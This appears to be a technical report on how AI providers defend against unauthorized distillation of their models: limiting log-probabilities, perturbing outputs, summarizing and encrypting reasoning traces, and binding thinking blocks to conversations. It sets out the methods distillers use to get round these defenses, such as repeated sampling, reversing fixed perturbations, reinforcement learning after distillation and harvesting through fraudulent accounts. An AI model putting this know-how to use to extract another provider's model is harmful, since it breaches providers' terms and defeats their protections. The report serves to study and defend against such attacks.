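# Defenses that make a model's outputs harder to distill or easier to trace

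## How a model is trained on another's outputs, and how a defense is judged

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to turn large, expensive models into small, cheap ones. An outsider can also use it to copy part of what a model can do without access to its weights, the learned numbers that a company keeps on its own servers. The outsider needs only access to the model's API, the interface through which software sends it requests. Companies that sell this access, called providers in this report, therefore have a reason to make their models' outputs harder to learn from, or to make a copy easier to trace.

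Most distillation is uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation as authorized when it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive license. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives the examples of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open versions, and OpenAI, which offers distillation tools to its business customers. Unauthorized distillation, according to the Forum, often involves covert or indirect access and a breach of the developer's terms of use. For instance, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting over 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.

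Definitions of unauthorized distillation vary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) includes any systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another model. This covers even a developer who only uses the teacher to grade a student's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves the term "distillation attacks" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, and CNAS limits its own term to extraction that serves a foreign adversary. These narrower definitions matter little for a technical defense, since a watermark works the same way regardless of who trains on the outputs. Here, a distiller is any party that distills a model without its provider's consent.

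Much of the difficulty in this field comes from the fact that a request doesn't show whether its sender has permission to distill the model. The Forum concedes that every method it lists also has benign uses. A student and a distiller may ask for the same worked proof in identical words, so a defense that spoils the reply for the distiller also spoils it for the student.

### From logits to text

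A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

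| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Sydney | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

The model generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the computation for the next position. It draws the most likely token nearly every time at a low temperature, and draws other tokens more often at a high one. Providers that disclose probabilities usually give their logarithms, called log-probabilities. At T = 1 the log-probability of "Canberra" is ln 0.844, or about −0.17.

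### What a student can learn from

A student can train on the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens or only on the token the teacher sampled, and the full set of probabilities is much more useful. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called these probabilities soft targets and pointed out that much of the information is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

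Training on soft targets compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, both at the same temperature. At every position, the student's logit for each token in the vocabulary gets a correction proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ, the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. If the student gives "Sydney" 40% and "Melbourne" 1%, a single example at T = 1 pushes "Sydney" down towards the teacher's 11.4% and "Melbourne" up towards the teacher's 4.2%.

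Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they adjusted one parameter, the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

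A distiller outside the company rarely gets the column. It gets text, and trains on it by supervised fine-tuning: it collects prompts, records the teacher's replies, and adjusts the student until the student would be likely to write the same replies. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out the quantity that this training minimizes, which in words is

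loss = − Σ log P(next token of the teacher's reply | the prompt and the reply so far)

where P is the student's probability and the sum runs over every token of every reply. A token to which the student gives 20% adds 1.61 to the loss, and one to which it gives 80% adds 0.22. Text is a thinner signal than probabilities, because each position shows one draw and hides the rest. A distiller can make up some of the difference by putting the same question many times. At T = 1 the teacher in the table would answer "Sydney" about once in nine tries, and the frequencies slowly reveal the column. The price is a great many more calls.

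A student model learns much more from text that includes a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Ma and colleagues define a trace as a series of intermediate steps followed by the answer. If the problem is 37 × 48, the bare answer, 1776, gives the student only a few tokens to imitate and doesn't show how to reach them, so the student can do little more than memorize it. A trace that multiplies 37 by 50 to get 1850, then subtracts 37 × 2 = 74 to get 1776, breaks the problem into steps that a weaker model can already manage, and the same method works for 37 × 49. This is why the Forum calls traces a prime target.

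OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, compares students trained on exact traces with students trained on high-level summaries, in coding and defensive security work. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the students trained on exact traces did better after supervised fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts problems and successful attempts become more likely).

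### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can intervene at several points between the teacher's logits and the distiller's training set. It can withhold log-probabilities from the API's responses or replace a reasoning trace with a summary. It can also use output perturbation, which means changing the probabilities before each token is sampled, or rewriting the finished reply, so that a student learns less from it. It can add a watermark, a secret statistical bias that the owner can test for later, in the hope that the bias will reappear in any model trained on the text. Finally, it can control access by verifying accounts, capping their usage and checking traffic for bulk harvesting.

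Withholding and perturbation are meant to make the copy worse. A watermark doesn't affect the copy's quality but gives the provider evidence of the copying. Account controls limit how much material a distiller can gather. Providers combine these measures, and OpenAI describes its approach as layers of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Each kind of measure can still fail separately and needs a test suited to its aim.

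### Two margins

For defenses that try to spoil the copy, Ma and colleagues give a test with two sides. Train one student on the teacher's ordinary replies and another on the defended replies, then measure both students, and the teacher with and without the defense, on the same questions. The defense succeeds if

accuracy of the ordinary student − accuracy of the student trained on defended replies > δ

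accuracy of the ordinary teacher − accuracy of the defended teacher ≤ ε

with δ (delta) a large margin and ε (epsilon) a small one. Some invented numbers show how the two conditions work together. Let the ordinary teacher score 90% and the ordinary student 60%, and set δ at 15 percentage points and ε at 2.

| Invented defense | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Result |
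|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 40% | 1 point | 20 points | passes |
| B | 74% | 32% | 16 points | 28 points | fails: customers lose too much |
| C | 90% | 55% | 0 points | 5 points | fails: the student barely suffers |

Defense B harms the student most, but it is worthless because it does so by ruining the teacher, which any provider can do. How small ε has to be is a commercial question. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) judge in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that even a 10% relative fall in the teacher's performance would probably rule out a defense in practice. For a teacher that scores 90%, that is a fall of 9 percentage points.

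Neither inequality accounts for how good the student was before distillation. If Defense A's student started at 38%, the distiller has gained only 2 points and would likely give up. If it started at 20%, the distiller has doubled its model's score, but the defense still passes. Accuracy is also a narrow measure of what customers lose. A provider that hides the reasoning trace completely can leave the teacher's score unchanged, for an ε of zero, though its customers can no longer check the steps. Ma and colleagues partly address this by requiring that altered traces keep the meaning of the originals as well as the right answer.

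Watermarks need a different test, which the same paper also provides. A student trained on marked replies must show the mark with a probability of at least 1 − ε, while a student trained on unmarked replies may trigger the detector with a probability of at most ε. This second probability is the false positive rate, and it must be low for an accusation of copying to be credible. Watermarking must also change the accuracy of both the teacher and the student by at most ε, since the provider wants to trace the copy and has no need to weaken it.

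### Stating the threat model

All of these scores depend on what the distiller does, so a defender can make a defense look stronger by testing it against a weak distiller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) found that published evaluations of output perturbation mostly assumed a distiller who asks each question once, keeps every reply and trains on the replies unedited. The paper proposes that any claim for a defense should come with a three-part threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to do.

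The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls the distiller can make to the teacher. Money, rate limits and account bans all constrain it. A distiller that can make 15,000 calls before the provider bans its accounts has Q = 15,000.

The data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts the distiller has. A distiller with 5,000 algebra problems and no easy way to write more has D = 5,000. Earlier work tended to combine the two budgets into one number, but they can easily differ, because good prompts are hard to produce and repeating a call is easy. With D at 5,000, a distiller with Q at 15,000 can ask each problem three times and keep the best attempt, while one with Q at 2,000 has to choose which problems to ask.

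The interface profile, P, describes the API in three stages: what the user can send, how the provider processes the reply, and what comes back. One example is an API that accepts a prompt and a temperature setting, summarizes the reasoning trace, and returns text without log-probabilities. Changing any part of this description creates a new profile. Anthropic made such a change starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, when it removed prefill, a feature of some APIs that lets the user write the opening words of the model's reply.

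This scheme does not count the work a distiller does on its own machines, including filtering replies, cleaning them up and training the student. That seems right, because the provider can meter only calls to its model.

Suppose Defense A's developers tested it with Q = D = 5,000. A distiller with 15,000 calls could ask again wherever the first answer was wrong. If the student trained on this better collection reaches 52%, its loss shrinks from 20 points to 8, below the δ of 15, and Defense A fails even though it hasn't changed. The 20-point loss was measured against one particular distiller, and readers can't tell which one without Q, D and P. Libon and colleagues produced a real reversal of this kind with antidistillation sampling, a defense that biases the teacher's choice of tokens. They worry that companies and regulators will rely on such figures as proof of protection.

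One way to set a fair query budget, Q, is the matched-utility budget, which is based on how many calls an honest customer would need to get a correct answer. Defense B's teacher is right 74% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance of being right, the customer would need an average of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, calls per question. A distiller should be allowed at least as many, which comes to about 6,800 calls for 5,000 prompts. A defense that lowers the teacher's accuracy more must therefore withstand a larger budget.

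Javaheri and colleagues object that even this framework stops too early, because evaluations measure the student straight after distillation, when a serious distiller would go on to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a student that solves a problem at least occasionally, so that there is a success to strengthen. A student that is right once in 50 attempts on average has only 2% accuracy on that problem, which makes the defense look successful, but it has a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in 50 attempts. In their experiments on mathematics problems, distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than either alone.

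They also found that the advantage of full traces over traces rebuilt from summaries largely disappeared after the second stage. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, though OpenAI tested coding and security work and used only light reinforcement learning. The students that Javaheri and colleagues put through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a model a rival laboratory would train, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain. But developers of large models already routinely alternate the two kinds of training, and a distiller with the hardware has little reason to stop after the first stage.

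## Withholding or coarsening token probabilities

When an API returns log-probabilities, a distiller gets some of the teacher's soft targets along with the text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a study of how bias planted in a teacher reaches its students, describes training on soft targets as using the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position. A provider can withhold these probabilities without changing the text of its replies.

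### Degrees of restriction

The mildest restriction is to return probabilities for only the top few tokens. With a limit of two, a distiller who asks for the capital of Australia, as in the earlier example, sees 84.4% for "Canberra" and 11.4% for "Sydney". If the vocabulary has only three tokens, the remaining 4.2% must belong to "Melbourne". But real vocabularies can have over 100,000 tokens, and the distiller can't tell how the remainder is divided among the other tokens.

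The effect of rounding depends on whether the provider rounds probabilities or log-probabilities. Rounding probabilities to whole percentage points still leaves 84%, 11% and 4% in the example, but it turns every probability below 0.5% into zero, including the tiny ones that Hinton and colleagues found informative. Rounding log-probabilities to one decimal place removes far less detail. A token with a probability of 0.01% has a log-probability of −9.21, which becomes −9.2, and no probability changes by more than about 5% of its value.

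A provider can also add random noise to the token probabilities. If every call gets fresh noise, a distiller can repeat the call and average the results. Averaging 25 calls reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a standard error of 0.01. The provider can prevent this by giving the same prompt the same noise every time, but a distiller may learn to undo a fixed alteration.

Google has provided accurate log-probabilities but limited how many requests per day can return them. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on its developer forum, a user reported reaching the daily limit after three calls. A cap like this barely affects someone who inspects a few replies, but it prevents bulk collection from one account. The strictest option is to return no log-probabilities.

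### How much a short list teaches

The most detailed measurements come from *Sparse Logit Sampling* by Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), who wanted to make distillation more efficient, not prevent it. They used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train 300-million-parameter students on web text. Some students learned from the text alone, some from the teacher's full distribution, and others from part of that distribution. The table gives each student's average loss when predicting text (lower is better) and how much it closed the gap between training on text alone and training on the full distribution.

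| What the student learned from | Loss | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Web text alone | 2.81 | 0% |
| Top 12 probabilities, used directly | 2.87 | −99% |
| Top 100, used directly | 2.77 | 55% |
| Top 1, with the repair described below | 2.81 | −5% |
| Top 5, with the repair | 2.78 | 44% |
| Top 20, with the repair | 2.76 | 73% |
| Top 100, with the repair | 2.75 | 97% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 2.75 | about 100% |
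| Full distribution | 2.75 | 100% |

Used directly, a list of 12 probabilities was worse than no distillation. The reason lies in the correction that each logit gets during training. With the full distribution, the correction is proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ, the student's probability minus the teacher's. With a shortened list it becomes

M × qᵢ − pᵢ

where M is the total probability of the tokens on the list, and pᵢ counts as zero for every other token. Training settles where this is zero, so the student aims for pᵢ / M instead of pᵢ. In the example with a limit of two, M is 95.8%. The student's target for "Canberra" rises from 84.4% to 88.1%, its target for "Sydney" rises from 11.4% to 11.9%, and "Melbourne" falls to nothing. The student becomes overconfident in the common tokens and never learns about the rare ones.

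Anshumann and colleagues removed much of this harm by giving the leftover probability to the token that actually came next in the training text, so that the targets again added up to 1. With this change, a list of 20 probabilities closed 73% of the gap, but a single probability still didn't help.

Drawing tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities worked better still. About 12 distinct tokens per position matched the full distribution, because random draws are right on average, while a top-12 list always leaves out the same tokens. In a check on one batch, the random draws pushed the student's weights in a direction 4 degrees away from that of the full distribution, compared with 58 degrees for the top-12 list and 30 for a top-300 list.

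These figures don't directly measure what a distiller loses when an API hides its probabilities. The text in the experiment came from the web, whereas a distiller trains on the teacher's own replies, which are samples from the teacher's distribution. Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. In a larger run, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, training directly on the top 12 probabilities again gave a worse loss than training on text alone (2.50 against 2.37). Yet the top-12 student scored slightly higher than the text-only student on a set of standard tasks (56.6 against 55.6), and a student trained on the full distribution scored 57.5. When another model judged the students' answers to instructions, the text-only student scored higher than the top-12 student (60.2 against 58.0).

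Longer lists seem to lose very little information. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.2-billion-parameter student on the top 100 probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Even without the repair, the student's training loss was nearly identical to that of a student trained on the full distribution. This was an easier case because the student was a compressed version of the teacher and already had much of the teacher's knowledge.

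Some abilities do depend on the rare tokens. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a project on training models for Thai, found that a student trained on the full distribution had a higher average test score than one trained on a top-k list. The gap was largest in Thai code-switching, the mixing of languages within a text. The two students scored about the same in mathematics and other tasks with a single correct answer. The paper's hypothesis is that the full distribution covers transliterations and mixed-language function words that a short list often drops.

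Returning probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the maximum in OpenAI's API, is a weak defense against distillation. Returning only the top one or two would probably withhold most of the benefit that the probabilities give a distiller.

### Altered probabilities and the nasty teacher

Researchers working on image classifiers tried changing the probabilities instead of hiding them. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a classifier that is nearly as accurate as a normal one but is a poor source for training a student. It is trained to give the right answer while making its probabilities as different as possible from those of an ordinary network. Shown a photograph of a BMW, it would still rank "BMW" first, but it might rate "carrot" above "garbage truck". Customers who read only the top answer lose little, while a student that copies all the probabilities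 learns false similarities between classes. On several datasets, students of nasty teachers did significantly worse than students of ordinary ones.

*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) soon undermined the protection with two methods that increased what students learned from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63% on standard datasets.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) identifies a general weakness in defenses of this kind. The same input generally produces the same altered output, so a distiller can collect pairs of inputs and outputs and train a model to reverse the alteration. For example, if a provider always swaps the second and third probabilities, anyone who notices can swap them back. Real alterations are more complicated, but a fixed rule leaves the same pattern in every reply, and more data makes that pattern easier to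 find.

Random alterations avoid this problem but can be averaged out. Savani and colleagues describe a proposal to avoid both problems by monitoring a user's queries and altering the logits only after the queries cross a threshold. Newer defenses for language models use learned transformations of the logits or vary the alteration from token to token.

A distiller can get around a nasty teacher more easily by ignoring its probabilities and training only on its top answer, since the defense has to keep the right answer on top for customers. The student loses the benefit of soft targets but avoids the misleading probabilities. Savani and colleagues cite later work on image classifiers in which returning only the top k logits tended to harm distillation. This matches the poor result from training directly on 12 probabilities, but the results with repaired lists show that much of the harm came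 from how the student used the probabilities.

### What OpenAI and Google return in late 2026

Log-probabilities used to be widely available. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers restricted them because of research published in 2024 on extracting model parameters through APIs.

OpenAI still returns log-probabilities for some models. Its API reference, *Create a model response*, sets a maximum of 20 candidate tokens per position and warns that the API may return fewer than the user requested. Developers must also switch reasoning off. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return log-probabilities. The September 3 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms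 this for GPT-6 Astra. The November entry on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't state whether those models return log-probabilities.

*GPT All-Model API*, documentation from the access reseller EvoLink, lists log-probabilities as available for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 but not for GPT-5.5 or the 5.6 family. Developers' tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, agree about the first three models, but some requests for two or more candidates ended in a server error. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 in April 2027, leaving fewer older models that provide log-probabilities.

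*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Within about a year, the newer Gemini 3 models had stopped returning them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

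| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 candidates, with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 family | None, according to EvoLink |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | Up to 20 candidates, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.x | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, according to J_Kvt |

A distiller can therefore get probabilities from OpenAI's cheaper models when they answer without reasoning, but not from GPT-6 Astra or from any reply that involved reasoning, which are the outputs a distiller would want most. Distillation may not be the reason for every restriction. The reply to J_Kvt gave no reason, and there may also be a technical one. A model that has already worked out its answer in a hidden trace may be almost certain of every word it then writes, so the probabilities of those words would be a poor guide to whether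 the answer is right.

### Rebuilding a probability by sampling

If a distiller estimates a hidden probability p by repeating a question, the number of samples it needs for a given standard error is

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

To estimate a token probability of 0.3 at one position with a standard error of 0.01, the distiller needs 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.0001, or 2,100 samples. The same samples also give estimates for the other common tokens at that position, but rare tokens need far more. Measuring a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 samples.

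Recovering the probabilities at every position in a reply multiplies the cost. Repeated replies to the same prompt soon diverge, so the distiller must make the teacher continue from the same partial reply at each position, which is hard without a prefill feature. Suppose the distiller can do this and wants the probabilities for 5,000 replies of 300 tokens each, with 500-token prompts. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol. At that price, taken here as typical, the 2,100 calls for one position cost $2.10 in input alone. One reply costs $630, and the full set costs about $3.15 million. Discounts for repeated prompts could cut the bill to a tenth, but the same 5,000 replies as plain text cost about $20, including output at $10 per million tokens.

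Most distillers don't need to recover the teacher's probabilities, because plain text already gives them an unbiased sample of its distribution. Training on text treats the sampled token as 100% likely and every other token as 0%, so a single example pushes the student too far towards "Canberra", or occasionally towards "Sydney". Over many draws, the average correction is qᵢ − pᵢ, the same as with the full distribution. Each token is a very noisy measurement, but a distiller can spread its measurements over thousands of different questions, and the student also learns something new from each one. This is a better use of the same budget than repeating a single question 2,100 times.

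The gains from extra draws also shrink quickly. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiment, an average of 2.4 distinct random tokens per position lowered the loss to 2.77, about two-thirds of the way from the loss with web text alone to the loss with the full distribution.

Text is also more practical to train on than token probabilities. A teacher's probabilities cover the tokens in its own vocabulary, and a student from another developer usually divides words into different tokens. A distiller using the probabilities would therefore have to translate between the two vocabularies, which is unnecessary with text. Libon and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the typical form of distillation for language models, and note that students of leading reasoning models have done well in mathematics and coding at a fraction of the usual training cost.

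Withholding log-probabilities removes a more efficient way to distill a model, but it doesn't affect distillers that don't use them. The loss matters most to a distiller with few prompts or a small query budget, and very little to one that can collect millions of replies.

### What legitimate users lose

Log-probabilities are useful to customers mainly as a measure of the model's confidence. Suppose a company uses a model to label messages as "fraud" or "safe". The company can block a message automatically if the model gives "fraud" a probability of 98%, and send it to a person if the probability is 55%. With only the label, it couldn't tell these two cases apart. The company can also check the probabilities against known examples and adjust its threshold if, say, only 90% of the messages scored at 98% are fraudulent. When Google introduced the feature, it recommended using it for this kind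 of classification, for autocomplete, and for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents.

Developers have complained when log-probabilities became unavailable. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that a classifier built on Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews had worked until that day and then returned only errors. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, used log-probabilities to score the confidence of labels, but they came back empty whenever the reply also had to follow a fixed data format, which automated classifiers often need. Users can find it hard to tell a deliberate restriction from a fault, and developers in the GPT-5.2 forum thread spent some time testing models and settings to find out which they were facing.

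Asking the model to write down its confidence is a poor substitute for token probabilities. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a developer who was sorting real news from fake asked GPT-4.1 for probabilities with ten decimal places and got values such as 0.96, 0.2 and 0.3. The developer wanted to measure how well the scores ranked real stories above fake ones, but coarse scores leave many stories tied. Even with more decimal places, the written number would still be generated text, which need not match the probability the model gave to its answer.

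Repeated sampling is more faithful, but it burdens customers more than distillers. A distiller can accept a noisy signal at each position because the errors average out over a large training set, while a company deciding about one message needs an accurate number for that message. To match the earlier precision, the company would have to pay for 2,100 calls instead of one, and even a standard error of 0.05 would take 84 calls.

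Withholding probabilities also makes work harder for researchers outside the company. Many tests of language models compare the probabilities of the possible answers, or check calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. Anshumann and colleagues could measure calibration in their student models because they had all the probabilities. The students that learned directly from the top 12 probabilities had an average calibration error of 4.7%, against 0.7% with the full distribution. For GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outside researcher has to estimate such figures from repeated answers, and very small probabilities, such as the chance of a rare but dangerous reply, take the most answers to estimate.

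## Hiding and protecting the reasoning trace

A provider that withholds log-probabilities still sends text, and the most instructive text a reasoning model writes is its trace. The provider can easily leave the trace out of the reply, but the model may need it again when the user asks a follow-up question or a program returns a test result. Providers have therefore had to find ways for the model to reread reasoning that the customer can't see.

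### From full traces to summaries

Some early reasoning models showed users their full trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, returned it through the API. Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Amazon's documentation for Claude models on its cloud. The sample code in Anthropic's own developer guide, also titled *Extended thinking*, prints a "thinking summary" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 before the answer. OpenAI also shows users only a summary, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November measures against reasoning extraction.

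A summary leaves out most of the search for an answer. When a model debugs a program, its trace might record three guesses about the cause, the tests that ruled out the first two, and the point where the model noticed its own mistake. The summary might be a single sentence: "Checked several possible causes and found an error in the date handling." A student trained on the summary learns what the teacher concluded, but gets little practice in forming a guess, testing it and dropping it when it fails.

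Only a provider that keeps its model on its own servers can hide the reasoning trace, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

### What a student loses with summaries

Anthropic measured how much summarizing reasoning traces hinders distillation by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that students trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Students trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%.

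Chance in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain this. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.804 × 0.196 / 500 + 0.718 × 0.282 / 500) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

and the gap of 8.6 points is about three times as large. The calculation ignores the variation between training runs, which can give different scores even with the same data.

The two final scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the teacher's help the summaries withheld, because that also depends on the student's score before distillation. If the student started at 60%, full traces added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, more than half as much. If it started at 70%, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries added only 1.8. Both final scores also come from a single programming benchmark.

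In OpenAI's comparison of summaries with full traces, the teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, the summaries were the ones users see, and both students started from the same model. 日本時事新聞 gives the students' scores on two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, before and after the light reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The token limits in the table are a weighted count of the output the student could use while reasoning.

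| Benchmark and stage | Token limit | Summaries | Full traces | Advantage of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench, after | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| ExploitBench, after | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% | −4.4 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
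| SEC-bench Pro, after | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

Training on full traces was clearly better than training on summaries when the students could reason at length. Under a tight limit, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, perhaps because a student that imitates full traces learns to write long ones and reaches the limit before it gets to an answer. A distiller that wants a cheap, fast model may therefore lose less by having only summaries than one that wants the strongest possible model.

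Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored about a ninth as high as the other student on SEC-bench Pro. Afterwards, it scored four-fifths as high. On ExploitBench, the ratio barely changed, rising from 68% to 73%. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of capabilities and plans further tests with other students and training methods.

Independent evidence is more limited and less favorable to hiding the trace. In the mathematics experiments by Javaheri and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning largely erased the advantage of full traces. A second stage longer than OpenAI's might also close more of the gap on the security benchmarks.

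Summaries therefore seem to make distillation less effective but not come close to preventing it. In the two-margin test of Ma and colleagues, the 8.6-point loss on SWE-bench Verified would fall short of the illustrative 15-point margin used earlier. But hiding the trace does not by itself lower the teacher's accuracy, so even a moderate loss for the student is attractive to a provider.

### Encrypted blocks

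An API that keeps no memory between calls can't simply delete the trace after each reply. With Anthropic's API, the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose an agent repairing a program reads a file, reasons about the fault and asks the customer's software to run a test. When the software sends back the result, the model has to continue from its earlier reasoning or redo it.

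Anthropic lets customers store a model's reasoning without being able to read it. According to Anthropic's help pages, the API returns the trace as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software stores and sends back unchanged with the next request. Anthropic then decrypts the block for the model. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning.

Encryption stops a customer from reading the block directly, but the model must still be able to read it and may repeat its contents. In 2026, distillers exploited weaknesses in how reasoning was protected, though OpenAI reports that the campaign it disrupted did not break the encryption. Both companies have since restricted when a model will accept a block.

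### Binding a block to its origin

Anthropic calls its restrictions preserved thinking. The main one ties a block to the conversation that produced it. Claude Fable 5.1 checks that nothing before the block has changed, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of available tools, and all earlier messages. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. According to Anthropic, this restriction applies on Fable 5.1 to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

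This kind of check can use a hash, a short code computed from a text. Changing even one character gives a different code. The provider can compute the hash of the conversation so far, seal it inside the block, and compare it with a new hash of the conversation when the block comes back, without having to judge whether a change was suspicious.

A second restriction limits which models can read a block. Only the model that produced it, or a newer one, can read a block from Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, and the API drops any such block that a customer sends to an earlier model. This prevents a model with older safeguards from exposing a newer model's reasoning. Fable 5.1 does accept reasoning from Opus 5 and earlier models, so a customer can upgrade in the middle of a conversation and keep the reasoning. A customer who then switches back loses the newer model's reasoning.

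Thinking blocks from the most recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the account is the organization on Anthropic's own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on the version of the service that Google manages. A company that divides its work among several Google Cloud projects may therefore have to link them before moving a conversation between them.

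OpenAI introduced similar rules with GPT-6.2. The table compares the two companies' restrictions.

| Restriction | Provider | What happens otherwise | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation must be unchanged | Anthropic | The API returns an error, unless the customer chooses to drop the block | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for newer accounts |
| The earlier conversation must be unchanged | OpenAI | The API discards all reasoning after the change | GPT-6.2 |
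| Older models may not read the block | Anthropic | The API drops the block | Blocks from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Older, less protected models may not read the reasoning | OpenAI | The older model doesn't get the reasoning | GPT-6.2 |
| The block must come from the same account or a linked one | Anthropic | The block doesn't work | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with a similar rule for Sonnet 5.5 |
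| If another account produced the block, it must be in good standing | Anthropic | The API can leave the block out and answer without it | Fable and Mythos models, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |

Honest customers seldom have a reason to use a block outside the conversation that produced it, so a provider can enforce these rules strictly without guessing at anyone's intentions. This is an advantage over most defenses against distillation. But the rules protect only stored reasoning, and don't stop a user from asking the model about its reasoning in an otherwise normal conversation.

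### Detecting attempts to extract reasoning

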